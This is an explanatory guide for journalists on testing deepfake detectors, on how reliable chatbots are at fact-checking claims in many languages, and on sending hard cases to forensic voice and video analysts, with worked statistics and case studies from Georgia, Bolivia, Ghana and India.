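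(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clips it gives 1%, so the network can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, and no more than that. A few false alarms raise the limit quickly. The table shows the highest false-positive rate that is still plausible, at the same level of confidence:

| Genuine clips tested | No false alarms | 1 false alarm | 3 false alarms |
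|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A test on thirty genuine clips is too small to show how often a detector raises false alarms. Even if the tool flags none of them, its false-positive rate could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 5% of incoming clips are synthetic and the tool catches 90% of those, only about a third of the clips it flags would be synthetic.

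The same limits apply to each group in the test set. If 100 of the network's 300 test clips are in Hausa and the tool flags none of them, its false-positive rate for Hausa could still be 3%. The formula also assumes that the clips are independent. Three hundred clips from ten speakers provide far less information than 300 from 150, because a detector that wrongly flags one voice can repeat the error on all of that person's clips.

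Catch rates are also uncertain, but a newsroom can estimate them with fewer clips because it doesn't need to know whether a tool catches 85% or 90% of fakes. If a tool catches 45 of 50 synthetic clips, its true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

### When two detectors agree

Many fact-checkers run a clip through several detectors and trust the result if they agree. If two detectors each flag 10% of genuine clips and their errors are unrelated, both will flag a genuine clip only 1% of the time. Suppose 5% of clips are AI-generated and each detector catches 90% of those. Then 81% of the joint flags will be right. If the detectors always make the same mistakes, both will flag 10% of genuine clips, and only 32% of the joint flags will be right, the same as with one detector. Detectors trained on the same recordings or built on the same pretrained model will fall somewhere in between.

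Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran three open detectors on 2,000 genuine photographs to measure how often they made the same mistakes. Based on their separate error rates, two or more detectors would have flagged about 19 photographs if their errors were unrelated, but they flagged 33. Two of the three detectors build on the same image model, SigLIP2, which may be why. On a smaller set, Ali added a commercial detector and OpenAI's watermark checker. At least one of the five tools flagged 28% of the genuine photographs. Requiring at least two tools to agree reduced that to 2% and still caught 91.5% of the AI-made images.

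That catch rate is less reliable than it looks because the AI images came from X, while the genuine ones were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. A local test has to avoid this mismatch in channel. Ali also does not establish whether one good detector with a stricter threshold would have done as well as requiring two to agree.

Some services combine detectors automatically, and their displays can mislead. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built a system that merged five scores, three of them from versions of a single detector. When they gave it a malformed picture, four scores went missing and the fifth gave a 2% chance of AI, but the system reported 99.85%. On ordinary pictures of faces, the combination they had fitted on other data did no better than the best individual score until they refitted it on the new pictures.

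Detectors complement each other more when they are trained on different material. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026), averaging the scores of two face detectors with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90 raised the AUROC to 0.94, a useful but modest gain. A newsroom that wants to rely on agreement between two detectors should count how many of its own genuine test clips both flag, instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

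### What TRIED covers

Some weaknesses don't appear in error rates at all, and WITNESS's TRIED benchmark covers many of these. Its name stands for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. Anlen and Wojciak based it on cases that the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force analysed between March 2023 and April 2025, and on interviews with fact-checkers and forensic experts. It has six criteria, most of which came from particular failures:

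| Criterion | A case or complaint behind it |
|---|---|
| Works in real conditions | A walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war was unlike anything in the detectors' training data |
| Explains its results | Fact-checkers often could not interpret confidence scores |
| Accessible to its users | One voice tool required knowledge of the programming language Python |
| Fair across groups and languages | Dark skin and heavy compression hindered the analysis of a Ghanaian politician's video |
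| Kept up to date | Some fact-checkers never returned to a tool that had once failed them |
| Fits with other ways of checking | Human experts caught a detector's false alarm on audio of Ghana's president |

Free access to detectors is not enough on its own. In a Mexican case, journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, and one tool flagged the original as manipulated.

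TRIED scores a detector using a checklist that developers fill in about their own tools. It contains no clips and measures no error rates, so it is not a benchmark in the usual sense. A "yes" earns three points, "to do" with a reason earns two, and "no" with a reason earns one. The maximum is 177, and anything above 143 counts as "truly effective". A developer who answered every question "to do" and gave a reason each time would score 118, which counts as "moderately effective", although the tool might do none of the things on the list.

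In its *Response to NIST's AI Standards "Zero Drafts" Pilot Project* (2025), WITNESS asked the US standards agency to build such criteria into formal standards and to require representative test data. Until something like that happens, TRIED will be most useful to newsrooms as a list of questions for suppliers. A newsroom can ask whether the training data included phone audio and forwarded files, when the detector was last updated, and what happens to uploads. If a supplier can't answer, the newsroom can rule out the detector without testing it.

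### Fees, uploads and new versions

A full test can take days if a service limits daily checks. At 100 a day, the network's 600 genuine clips and, say, 200 synthetic ones would take eight days. Ali faced that limit with a commercial detector and needed about four days to check 400 images. Anlen and Wojciak report that some cheap or free tools raised their prices after attracting many users, and that paid tools were not always reliable. Newsrooms that work in the same language can split the cost by pooling their clips and results.

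Uploading a clip gives it to the detector's supplier. A voice note from a source may contain names, a location or the source's own voice, so the newsroom should test with broadcast material and recordings by people who have agreed to the upload. It should read the supplier's rules on storage and deletion before sending anything else. The supplier might also train on the test clips, which would make the next test too easy, so the newsroom should keep some clips back for later tests.

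An open detector run on the newsroom's own computer avoids fees and uploads. It may not need special hardware, since Chen and Xu ran theirs at seven times playback speed on one processor core. It also stays the same until someone changes it, though it then falls behind new generators.

Commercial detectors can change without the user doing anything. Lin and colleagues caution that their measurements may not hold for long because suppliers update so often. The newsroom should record the date and version with every result and rerun the same set of about 50 clips each month. If a clip's score changes, the tool has changed and the old threshold may no longer hold. The newsroom should also retest with new synthetic clips when a new cloning tool becomes popular in the country.

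### When to leave a tool alone

The test gives a simple rule for published verdicts. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is synthetic by the catch rate divided by the false-positive rate:

odds after a flag = odds before × (TPR / FPR)

After tracing and watermark checks, perhaps 30% of the remaining items are synthetic, or odds of 0.43. For nine in ten flags to be right, the odds after a flag must be 9, so the detector's catch rate must be at least 21 times its false-positive rate. The newsroom should use the lowest plausible catch rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate in this comparison.

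A tool that flagged none of 300 genuine clips and caught 60 of 100 fakes passes easily, because it is about 50 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine clip, even allowing for sampling error. A tool tested on only 30 genuine clips can't pass even if it flagged none of them and caught every fake, because its false-positive rate could still be 9.5%. Chen and Xu's recalibrated detector also fails for one generator, because it caught 2% of that generator's fakes and flagged up to 0.8% of genuine videos. A flag would therefore raise the probability that a video is fake only from 30% to about 52%.

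If a newsroom runs every incoming item through the detector and only 5% are synthetic, the required ratio is 171. A test with 300 genuine clips can't establish that, since even a perfect catch rate would give a ratio of about 100. A small newsroom therefore can't justify publishing a verdict based on a detector's flag unless it has traced the item first.

A much lower ratio is enough for sorting the inbox. But the newsroom should not use a tool even for that if it flags genuine and synthetic local clips about equally often, or if nobody has tried it on genuine speech in the language.

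## Asking a language model whether a claim is true

If the candidate doesn't answer his phone and the election office has closed for the night, a reporter may ask a chatbot whether he is really withdrawing. Voters do the same. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, which covers 48 markets, found that one adult in ten gets news from an AI chatbot at least weekly (cited in Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, *Fair Fact-Checking*, 2026). The year before, the share was 7%. Among people under 35 it is now 16%. Journalists also use chatbots for narrower tasks. One told GIJN that she used Dubawa's chatbot to collect earlier fact-checks for a story about satire.

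### From memory or from a search

A chatbot can answer from memory, using only what its model learned in training, or it can search the web first and answer from the pages it finds. An answer from memory has no source page to cite and can't include recent news, such as a withdrawal announced last night. An answer without links is probably from memory, whatever its tone.

The language of the question can cause errors at several points. The model may misread a name or dialect word and check a different claim. Its search query may miss the right pages, which may be in another language. For a rumour about a district politician, there may be no relevant pages at all. If the model writes the language badly, it may also turn "nobody has confirmed this" into "no" in its answer.

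Most tests cover only part of this chain. Some give the model only the claim, some also supply the right document, and a few test the whole chatbot, including its search.

### The same claims in eight languages

Ahmad and colleagues tested memory alone. They put 1,500 claims, half of them true, to eight openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Every claim existed in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. For each one the researchers measured how much more strongly the model favoured TRUE than FALSE as its next word, and they calculated the AUROC from those scores. English led the other seven languages by 0.046 on average, but the lead varied a great deal:

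| Model | English | Average of the other seven | Arabic | Arabic after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.841 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.585 | 0.674 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.853 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.893 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.642 | 0.658 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.851 | 0.862 |

The smallest model did no better than guessing in Arabic. Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek-67B did almost as badly in Arabic as some models a tenth its size.

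The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers partway through its computation. On Arabic claims, the smallest model's probe reached an AUROC of 0.871. The model's internal numbers contained information that separated true claims from false ones, but its answers barely reflected it. Across all eight models, the researchers attribute 0.026 of the gap to weaker information outside English and 0.021 to the failure to use the information that is present.

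They explain the failure with a toy example. Suppose a model represents each claim by two numbers and takes its verdict from the first. In English, true claims have 2 in first place and false ones −2. In Arabic, true claims sit at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second number separates them perfectly, but the first is 4 or 6 either way, so the verdict is a coin toss. Rotating the Arabic points by 90 degrees around their centre, then moving that centre to the English one, puts the difference where the model looks for it. The correction does the same with thousands of numbers, at up to three of the model's layers:

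corrected numbers = (numbers for the claim − Arabic average) × rotation + English average

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the correction on 750 claims and tested it on the other 750. It closed 75% of the gap on average.

The study's results apply less to news than its title suggests. All 1,500 claims follow 18 sentence templates, though the paper describes them as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Two thirds state that two places are twin cities or share a border, or that a place has a certain official language. The templates also produce bad grammar, such as Polish nouns without their case endings, which may account for some of the gap. None of the eight languages is low-resource under the six-class scheme. A newsroom can't apply the correction to ChatGPT or Gemini because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. The correction also requires several hundred claims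 that exist in both languages.

### Models that accept almost anything

An AUROC doesn't show whether a model leans towards one verdict. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, took 500 facts from the database Wikidata and made four false versions of each by swapping in a wrong name or thing. They asked five models to judge all the statements in eight languages, again from memory. The last column averages the four kinds of false statement:

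| Model | Language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 80% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 88% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Japanese | 88% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 75% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Korean | 67% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Japanese | 70% | 81% |

The Llama model called nearly every Korean statement true, so it scored better in Korean than in English on the true statements alone. Gemini avoided this problem, although it had also written the test statements, which may have helped it.

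This bias is dangerous for fact-checkers because most of the claims they publish on are false. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) collected 137,393 claims that fact-checking organisations had rated plainly true or plainly false, and 91% were false. Out of 100 such claims, the Llama model would accept about 66 false ones as true in Korean and 25 in English. A model that answered "false" every time would be right on 91% of these claims, so a newsroom testing a model needs to include true claims as well.

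### Claims that fact-checkers have already judged

Qazi and colleagues tested nine models without search on 5,000 claims from their collection, which were in 47 languages and about 40% true. They asked everyday questions such as "Is this true?" in the language of each claim. The models differed most in how often they declined to give a clear verdict. GPT-4o was right in up to 89% of its verdicts but gave one on fewer than 40% of the claims. Llama-2 7B gave a verdict on up to 88% and was right about 60% of the time. At roughly those rates, 100 claims would produce about 4 wrong verdicts from GPT-4o and 35 from Llama-2 7B. Small models cost less than $0.10 per 1,000 claims at the time, and GPT-4o cost $2.22, so the newsrooms with the least money have a reason to choose the model that gives the most wrong verdicts.

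Accuracy on Portuguese and Hindi claims was up to 4.3% lower than on English ones. A claim's region mattered more than its language. Five of the models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, were 6% to 12% less accurate on claims about the Global South than on claims about the Global North. Most of the larger models also gave 22% to 28% fewer verdicts on Global South claims. An abstention does less harm than a wrong verdict, but it leaves a reporter in Lagos or Lahore with less help. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which tested five models of the same generation on 61,500 claims in 30 languages, also found weaker results in underrepresented languages.

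All of these models are now old, and none could look anything up. The tests of complete chatbots are smaller, and their results disagree. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, audited ten leading chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses repeated a false claim or gave no answer, and responses in Spanish were also worse than those in English. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that current chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. A year of progress probably explains some of the difference. But organisations like NewsGuard track propaganda from those three countries closely, so the chatbots probably had good material to find. Local rumours, such as one about a village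 councillor, rarely get that attention.

A chatbot's accuracy may now depend more on what its search finds than on how well it reasons. Machine Brief's *AI Chatbots* summarises a study in which chatbots answered 79% of Hindi questions correctly, against 89–91% in the other languages tested. Over 70% of all errors came from failing to find the right source. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi source. Accuracy also fell from 88–96% to 19–70% when a question contained a subtle false assumption. Asking "Is the candidate withdrawing?" is therefore much safer than asking "Why is the candidate withdrawing?", which assumes that the candidate is.

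Asking several chatbots doesn't settle whether a claim is true either. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a fact-checking platform, had five frontier models rate 1,000 claims from its users on a five-point scale from true to false. The models disagreed on 63% of the claims. Some of those disagreements must be mild, such as "true" against "mostly true", but a reporter who asks only one model won't learn that the others disagree.

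### African languages, with the document supplied

The best evidence on African languages leaves search out. Azime and colleagues gave each model a document and a claim, and asked whether the document supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information. Guessing would score 33%. The health documents were the same in every language, which makes those scores comparable. The table sets the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open model Gemma-3-27B beside the amount of text in one large web collection:

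| Language | Text in the collection | GPT-5.2 | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 88% | 80% |
| Swahili | 2,400 MB | 85% | 74% |
| Hausa | 630 MB | 83% | 68% |
| Amharic | 509 MB | 87% | 72% |
| Yoruba | 239 MB | 82% | 45% |
| Twi | 25 MB | 79% | 44% |
| Wolof | 5 MB | 77% | 45% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong on about one claim in six across the ten African languages and one in nine in English. That gap is real but tolerable if somebody checks the answers. The open model performed too poorly in Yoruba, Twi and Wolof to be useful. GPT-5.2's gap was wider on news and cultural topics, where it scored 98% in English and averaged 80% in the African languages, but each language was tested on different documents, which may explain some of the difference.

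A newsroom that has to use an open model can improve it cheaply by putting solved examples in the prompt. AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted to African languages, went from 34% to 77% on the health claims when the researchers added three examples. Without them, it gave almost the same answer to every claim. The examples did not improve GPT-5.2's results.

These are favourable conditions, because somebody had already found the right document. In Azime and colleagues' search tests, the software often missed documents in other languages, which suggests that a chatbot working alone would do worse. The health claims also began in English, and translators put them into the African languages. *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) likewise built its Telugu test by translating from English. Such tests measure whether a model can read Wolof or Telugu, but they contain none of the claims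 that circulate only in those languages.

### Does it help to translate first?

If a model holds information that it uses badly in Arabic, asking in English ought to bring it out. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested this with 190 claims per language and two small open models. Each model received evidence with the claim, taken from a fact-check article after software had removed the sentences that gave the verdict. The translated claims went through GPT-4o mini:

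| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64% | 51% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 51% | 43% |

Translation more than doubled the Llama model's scores and helped the other model a little. But the collection has no true claims in these languages and most of its claims are rated "refuted", so the scores largely reflect how often a model answered "refuted". Translation may simply have made the Llama model more likely to give that answer. Shah's results can't show whether the Llama model would also have rejected more true claims.

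Stronger models have less to gain from translation into English. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, English led by only 0.006 on Qwen-32B and 0.014 on Llama-70B, so even perfect translation could not gain more than that. In the African health test, where the English version was the original, perfect translation would have raised GPT-5.2's score by 11 points in Wolof and 1 point in Amharic. Machine translation out of Wolof is far from perfect, so the real gain would be smaller and might be negative. Ahmad and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that translation pipelines themselves treat languages unequally.

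Translation can do harm that these figures don't measure. It can drop a negation or mangle a name, and an English query tends to bring up English pages. Translating first is worth trying for a claim about vaccines. To check the claim that the candidate has withdrawn, the reporter should also search in the local language, and a colleague should compare the English wording with the original before anyone relies on the answer.

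Whatever the language, errors in the evidence hurt a model's accuracy more than irrelevant text does. When Shah altered details in the sentences most relevant to the claim, the Llama model's English score fell from 80% to between 17% and 22%. Mixing in unrelated sentences lowered scores much less. One convincing page with a changed date or name can mislead a chatbot in the same way, so the reporter has to open the links.

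### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

People also show chatbots pictures and videos and ask whether they are AI-made. A general chatbot is a poor tool for this. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots for NewsGuard on videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, after removing the visible watermark. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made 95% of the time, ChatGPT, which OpenAI also makes, 92.5%, and Gemini 78%. The chatbots rarely warned users that they can't reliably judge such material. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT gave this warning in 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%.

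During deadly protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir in 2025, people shared a picture of men marching with flags and torches. AFP (2025) found that Google's Gemini model had generated it, yet both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as a genuine photograph of the protest. Chatbots also often gave wrong answers about genuine photographs in a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reported by Columbia Journalism Review. The center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by agency photojournalists and asked whether each was real and where, when and by whom it was taken.

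Chatbots do no better with audio. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* compared detectors and chatbots, seven of which could check audio. The two that did best, Sensity and Resemble.ai, are dedicated detectors. Reporters who use Gemini to look for watermarks should check each file in a separate chat, because Lead Stories (2026) found that the app can confuse the results of different files in the same conversation.

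The longest record of such errors comes from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their own article on it. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Several models accepted an AI-generated image of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-made. Two errors involved South Asian communities in Britain. Grok and a Gemini model mistook a Green Party candidate's campaign video in Bengali for a victory celebration, and Grok described a Gujarati community event in Blackburn as a council meeting. Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

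Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and added that the questions contained links to posts instead of the pictures. These are fair criticisms of the trial as a measure of what ordinary users see. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online.

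That timing matters because the answers often changed once a fact-check had been published. All the models that had got the Ryanair picture and the Bengali video wrong gave correct answers after Full Fact's articles appeared, and some cited the articles. On other items, some models repeated their mistakes, including Gemini 3.1 Pro on the market fire. A reporter looking into a new rumour in Hausa or Khmer may ask a chatbot before anyone has published a check, and its answer at that stage deserves no more weight than an anonymous tip.

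## Sending hard cases to specialists and publishing the result

By this stage the reporter may have a voice note with no earlier copy, no watermark, and conflicting results from two detectors, neither of which has been tested on the language spoken in it. The remaining option is to ask professional forensic analysts. Two services take such cases from newsrooms without their own laboratory, one run by WITNESS and the other based in India.

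### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS started the Force in March 2023. When a journalist, fact-checker or human rights defender sends in a suspicious item, WITNESS passes it to some of the forensic teams that have agreed to help, and each team examines it with its own tools. WITNESS staff then explain the technical findings in terms a fact-checker can use and note anything that may have weakened the result, such as background noise.

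Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026) describes a case from March 2026, when journalists at the news agency AFP wanted to know whether a video of a bomb exploding in the Israeli port of Haifa was genuine. WITNESS passed the video to Recod.ai, an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil. Mateus de Padua Vicente, a doctoral student there, examined it frame by frame because his tools analyse only still images. The trail of smoke was too smooth, the light on it didn't fit the position of the sun, and the picture blurred just as the explosion happened. He reported that the video was probably fake.

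Recod.ai received 20 suspicious videos in 2025 and about 10 in the first months of 2026. These figures cover only one laboratory's share. WITNESS does not seem to publish how many requests the Force gets, which languages they are in, how many it turns away or how long it takes to answer. A newsroom with an election in two days would most want to know the response time.

WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases analysed, because of heavy compression or a lack of representative training data. The Force takes some of the most difficult cases, so the tools would fail less often on the ordinary mix of items a newsroom receives. But a newsroom that has already traced its items and checked for watermarks will send only the difficult ones, so it should expect the tools to give no reliable result about a third of the time. The experts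 can still settle some of those cases by other means.

Language and sound quality caused many of the failures. Some tools could not process a leaked clip in which a former Cambodian prime minister supposedly orders an assassination, because they did not support Khmer (anlen, 2025, *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*). An earlier post by anlen describes a purported conversation between two Sudanese army leaders that nobody analysed because none of the available teams could handle Arabic, although it is a high-resource language. Anlen and Wojciak report that poor recordings led to inconclusive results in cases from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela, and that some experts refused very poor files.

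To help avoid these failures, a newsroom can send the clip with the first recipient's file, a transcript with an English translation, a note on the dialect, known recordings of the supposed speaker, and an explanation of whether it is asking about AI use, the speaker's identity or both.

### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) takes items from the public and journalists. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian fact-checking network, launched it with Meta's support in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the general election. Anyone can forward an audio note or video to its WhatsApp number (Meta, *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline*, 2024). A bot guides the sender and offers short videos on spotting synthetic media in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu.

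In *Year of elections*, the unit's head, Raina (2024), writes that staff review every file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detectors. If at least three indicate manipulation, they send the file to forensic partners. Once the partners reply, the unit publishes a report on its website and sends it to the person who forwarded the item. After the unit reported misuse to ElevenLabs, the company banned a series of users who had made voices for misinformation.

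By August 2024 the unit had reviewed "hundreds" of audio and video files, most of them videos. Raina doesn't give an exact total, turnaround time or share of inconclusive results. Demand has probably grown since then. In *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, Chowdhury (2026) counted 1,067 fact-checks published on the site BOOM in 2025. About a fifth dealt with AI-made material, double the earlier share.

The three-detector rule saves the experts' time, but it would work badly where the detectors don't cover the language. Suppose the unit runs five detectors with unrelated errors, and each flags 10% of genuine clips. Fewer than 1% of genuine clips would reach the forensic partners. If each detector catches 80% of fakes, 94% of the fakes would reach them. If each catches only 40%, as may happen with noisy clips in an unfamiliar dialect, 32% would. A newsroom that copies the method should also escalate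 items on which the detectors give conflicting results, and any important item in a language they don't cover.

### Whose voice is it?

Since an AI detector can't reveal a human mimic, forensic teams also compare the voice with known recordings of the person. In principle the two tests together separate most of the possibilities:

| Who made the withdrawal note | AI detector | Voice comparison |
|---|---|---|
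| The candidate himself | No AI | Match |
| Somebody using a clone of his voice | AI | Usually a match |
| A human mimic | No AI | Usually no match |
| An editor who rearranged his real words | No AI | Match |

The comparison software turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then measures how close the lists are. The resulting similarity score means little by itself. A score of 0.66 could be normal for two recordings of one man if one is a studio interview and the other a phone call, or normal for two cousins from the same town. The examiner has to know how the software scores known pairs, both of the same speaker and of different speakers, in similar conditions. The proper result is a likelihood ratio:

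likelihood ratio = chance of this similarity if the speaker is the same / chance of this similarity if the speaker is somebody else

Bellingcat (2017) published such a result while identifying a man known as Delfin, who was heard on intercepted calls linked to the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine. The University of Colorado Denver compared his voice with a phone call to a retired Russian general, Nikolai Tkachev, and got a ratio of 428. That is "moderately strong support" that the speaker was the same, on the scale of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes.

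The summary that Bellingcat printed instead described it as 428 times more likely that the speaker was Delfin than that it was anybody else. This is a common and serious mistake, because the ratio, like a detector's flag, only multiplies the odds that the other evidence gives. If 1,000 people could equally well have made the call, a ratio of 428 raises the probability for one of them from 0.1% to 30%. If other evidence has narrowed the field to ten people, it raises the probability from 10% to 98%.

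Finding good reference recordings is the hard part. Their origin must be certain, and they should resemble the disputed clip in language, age, mood and equipment. A rally speech is a poor match for a whispered phone call. In Venezuela, Anlen and Wojciak found that such tools were no use in a case about a local journalist, because there was too little public speech to compare. Language Log's *Deep fake audio* describes a case from Haiti where there was plenty. In July 2021 official accounts published a voice note from Martine Moïse, whose husband, the president, had just been assassinated. The news site AyiboPost asked teams in the United States and France to check it, and both found that the voice differed from her earlier recordings. But the attackers had also shot her, and injury, medication or a hospital phone can change a voice, so the site was right to write only that the voice "might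 not be" hers.

### A call to the election observers

A 2024 case from Georgia is unusually well documented. On 29 October, three days after the parliamentary election, a Russian-language Telegram channel published a recorded phone call. In it, a man calling himself Giorgi Taktakishvili, co-founder of the civic movement Vote for Europe, tells Katya Andrusz, spokesperson for the international election observers, not to take a bribe from the ruling party. A lawyer who shared the recording presented it as a terrorist threat.

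Myth Detector's *What do we know about the "terrorist" phone call* shows how the Georgian fact-checking site went about it. Its reporters first asked the people involved. Andrusz confirmed that she had received the call and had asked the man to write to her, which he never did. Taktakishvili denied making it and pointed out that the caller got the name of his own movement wrong, saying "Choose Europe". The call had therefore taken place, and what remained was whether the caller was a voice clone or an impostor. The reporters put that to four organisations:

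| Organisation | Test for AI | Comparison with Taktakishvili's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis Analytics | TrueMedia's detectors gave 99%, 76%, 16% and 13%; another tool gave 12.9% | Similarity of 0.66 with one tool, 24% with another; a Russian accent and a deeper voice |
| WITNESS (three teams) | One team saw a high probability of AI, one found no sign of it, and one examined only the file | Much lower score than four authentic samples |
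| Deepfakes Analysis Unit | Two tools suggested AI, one found none and one was undecided; four of six open classifiers gave over 50% | – |
| Validia | First judged it more likely not AI, then possibly AI-assisted | Accent differed, pitch and tone were similar |

The evidence is good that somebody impersonated Taktakishvili, but it leaves open whether they used AI. Myth Detector went further than the table supports when it concluded that all four organisations' findings revealed manipulation of Taktakishvili's voice. Two of the organisations used the same TrueMedia tool, and Validia's analysis came through the Indian unit, so the four findings were not independent. A human impostor without AI would explain the mismatched voice, the accent and the wrong name. Software that converts one person's speech into another's voice would explain them too, along with the partial resemblance that Validia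 noticed.

Civil Georgia's *MDF* came closer when it reported that the recording "may have been technically edited or synthesized". In it, the head of the foundation behind Myth Detector also alleged that the affair was a Russian operation, partly because the calls came from a district near the Russian border. But the area code for that district came from a call to the Latvian observers, and Myth Detector gives no number for the call to Andrusz.

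### An archimandrite, a businessman and a minister's audio

In the case of the archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, the fact-checkers asked both questions from the start. According to OC Media, he often appeared in the media and at the daily protests in Tbilisi, so reference recordings should have been easy to find. But OC Media spells his name Kurashvili, so a foreign expert searching for "Yurashvili" could easily miss them. Wojciak and anlen do not report what the teams concluded.

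A series of calls leaked during Bolivia's 2025 election. In one case, six days before the vote, an Argentine outlet published what it described as a conversation in Chonchocoro prison between the jailed governor of Santa Cruz and his advisers. El Día's *Filtración de presunto audio sacude la recta final de la campaña electoral* (2025) covered the political row and noted that nobody had verified the recording. An adviser did much of the talking, and advisers have far fewer public recordings to compare a voice against than governors do.

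One of the Force's teams tested another leak, in which the businessman Marcelo Claure supposedly talks about his influence over the Bolivian media, by cloning Claure's voice and comparing the clone with the leak. The idea is that a faked leak should resemble a clone in ways that his real speech does not. The method needs skilled people and plenty of clean speech, and it could mislead if the forger used a different cloning program. Wojciak and anlen don't give the result of the comparison. They also mention alleged recordings of the Iraqi politician Nofal Abu Raghif without giving an outcome, so other fact-checkers can't learn much from that case.

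Edited audio can mislead without any synthetic speech, as in the last row of the voice table. In May 2026 a Bolivian vice minister presented a recording of Evo Morales as recent. According to Ground News' *Government Presents as Recent an Audio by Evo Morales*, the fact-checkers of Bolivia Verifica matched its words and sounds to a genuine recording broadcast in June 2025 and found that someone had cut and reordered the pieces. Neither an AI detector nor a voice comparison would have revealed the edit, because the speech was real and the speaker was Morales.

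### Genuine recordings dismissed as AI

A politician can easily claim that something is AI-generated, and refuting the claim can take days. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech, in which he made controversial promises, as a deepfake. The Force's experts confirmed that the video was genuine but struggled to produce evidence, because a tool that finds no AI traces may have missed them. According to anlen, the persuasive evidence was visible in the video itself, which had several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign language interpreter. Faking all of these together would have been almost impossible at the time.

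Newer video models weaken that argument for a single clip, but they don't help a forger explain what several hundred people saw. A newsroom defending a genuine recording should therefore look for the original file on the phone that made it, a recording by someone else, and witnesses. For a phone call, the person at the other end may be enough, as Andrusz was. Very few of these checks depend on the language of the recording.

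Detectors can make matters worse by flagging authentic footage, as public ones did with a video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video used as evidence in a court case against protesters. The Force's experts traced the alarm to blurred areas and a red circle added to mark a detail. These are ordinary edits, so reporters should ask for a copy without them.

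### Wording a finding that is only probable

Myth Detector's *The Phone Conversation in Which Zelensky Allegedly Plans to Evacuate His Parents* shows how percentages can mislead readers when published. Background noise interfered with one detector, which split the recording into ten-second pieces and gave them different scores. A second tool gave 22%, which the article explains as the part of the voice identified as human, and a third gave a 37.31% likelihood that the recording was real. The final verdict was that the call was fake.

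The verdict may well be right, but these numbers don't establish it. A detector's score rarely measures what share of a voice is real or fake, and it is a probability only if somebody has calibrated it on similar recordings. If 37.31% were the probability that the call was genuine, a newsroom that printed "fake" on such evidence would be wrong more than one time in three. The two decimals suggest a precision that no detector has on a noisy phone call.

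It is better to publish separate findings on the claim, the speaker and the method, each worded to fit its own evidence. For the withdrawal note, they might read:

| What the newsroom has established | What it can publish |
|---|---|
| The candidate and the election office both say he is running | "He has not withdrawn." |
| The voice differs from five comparable interviews | "The speaker is very probably somebody else." |
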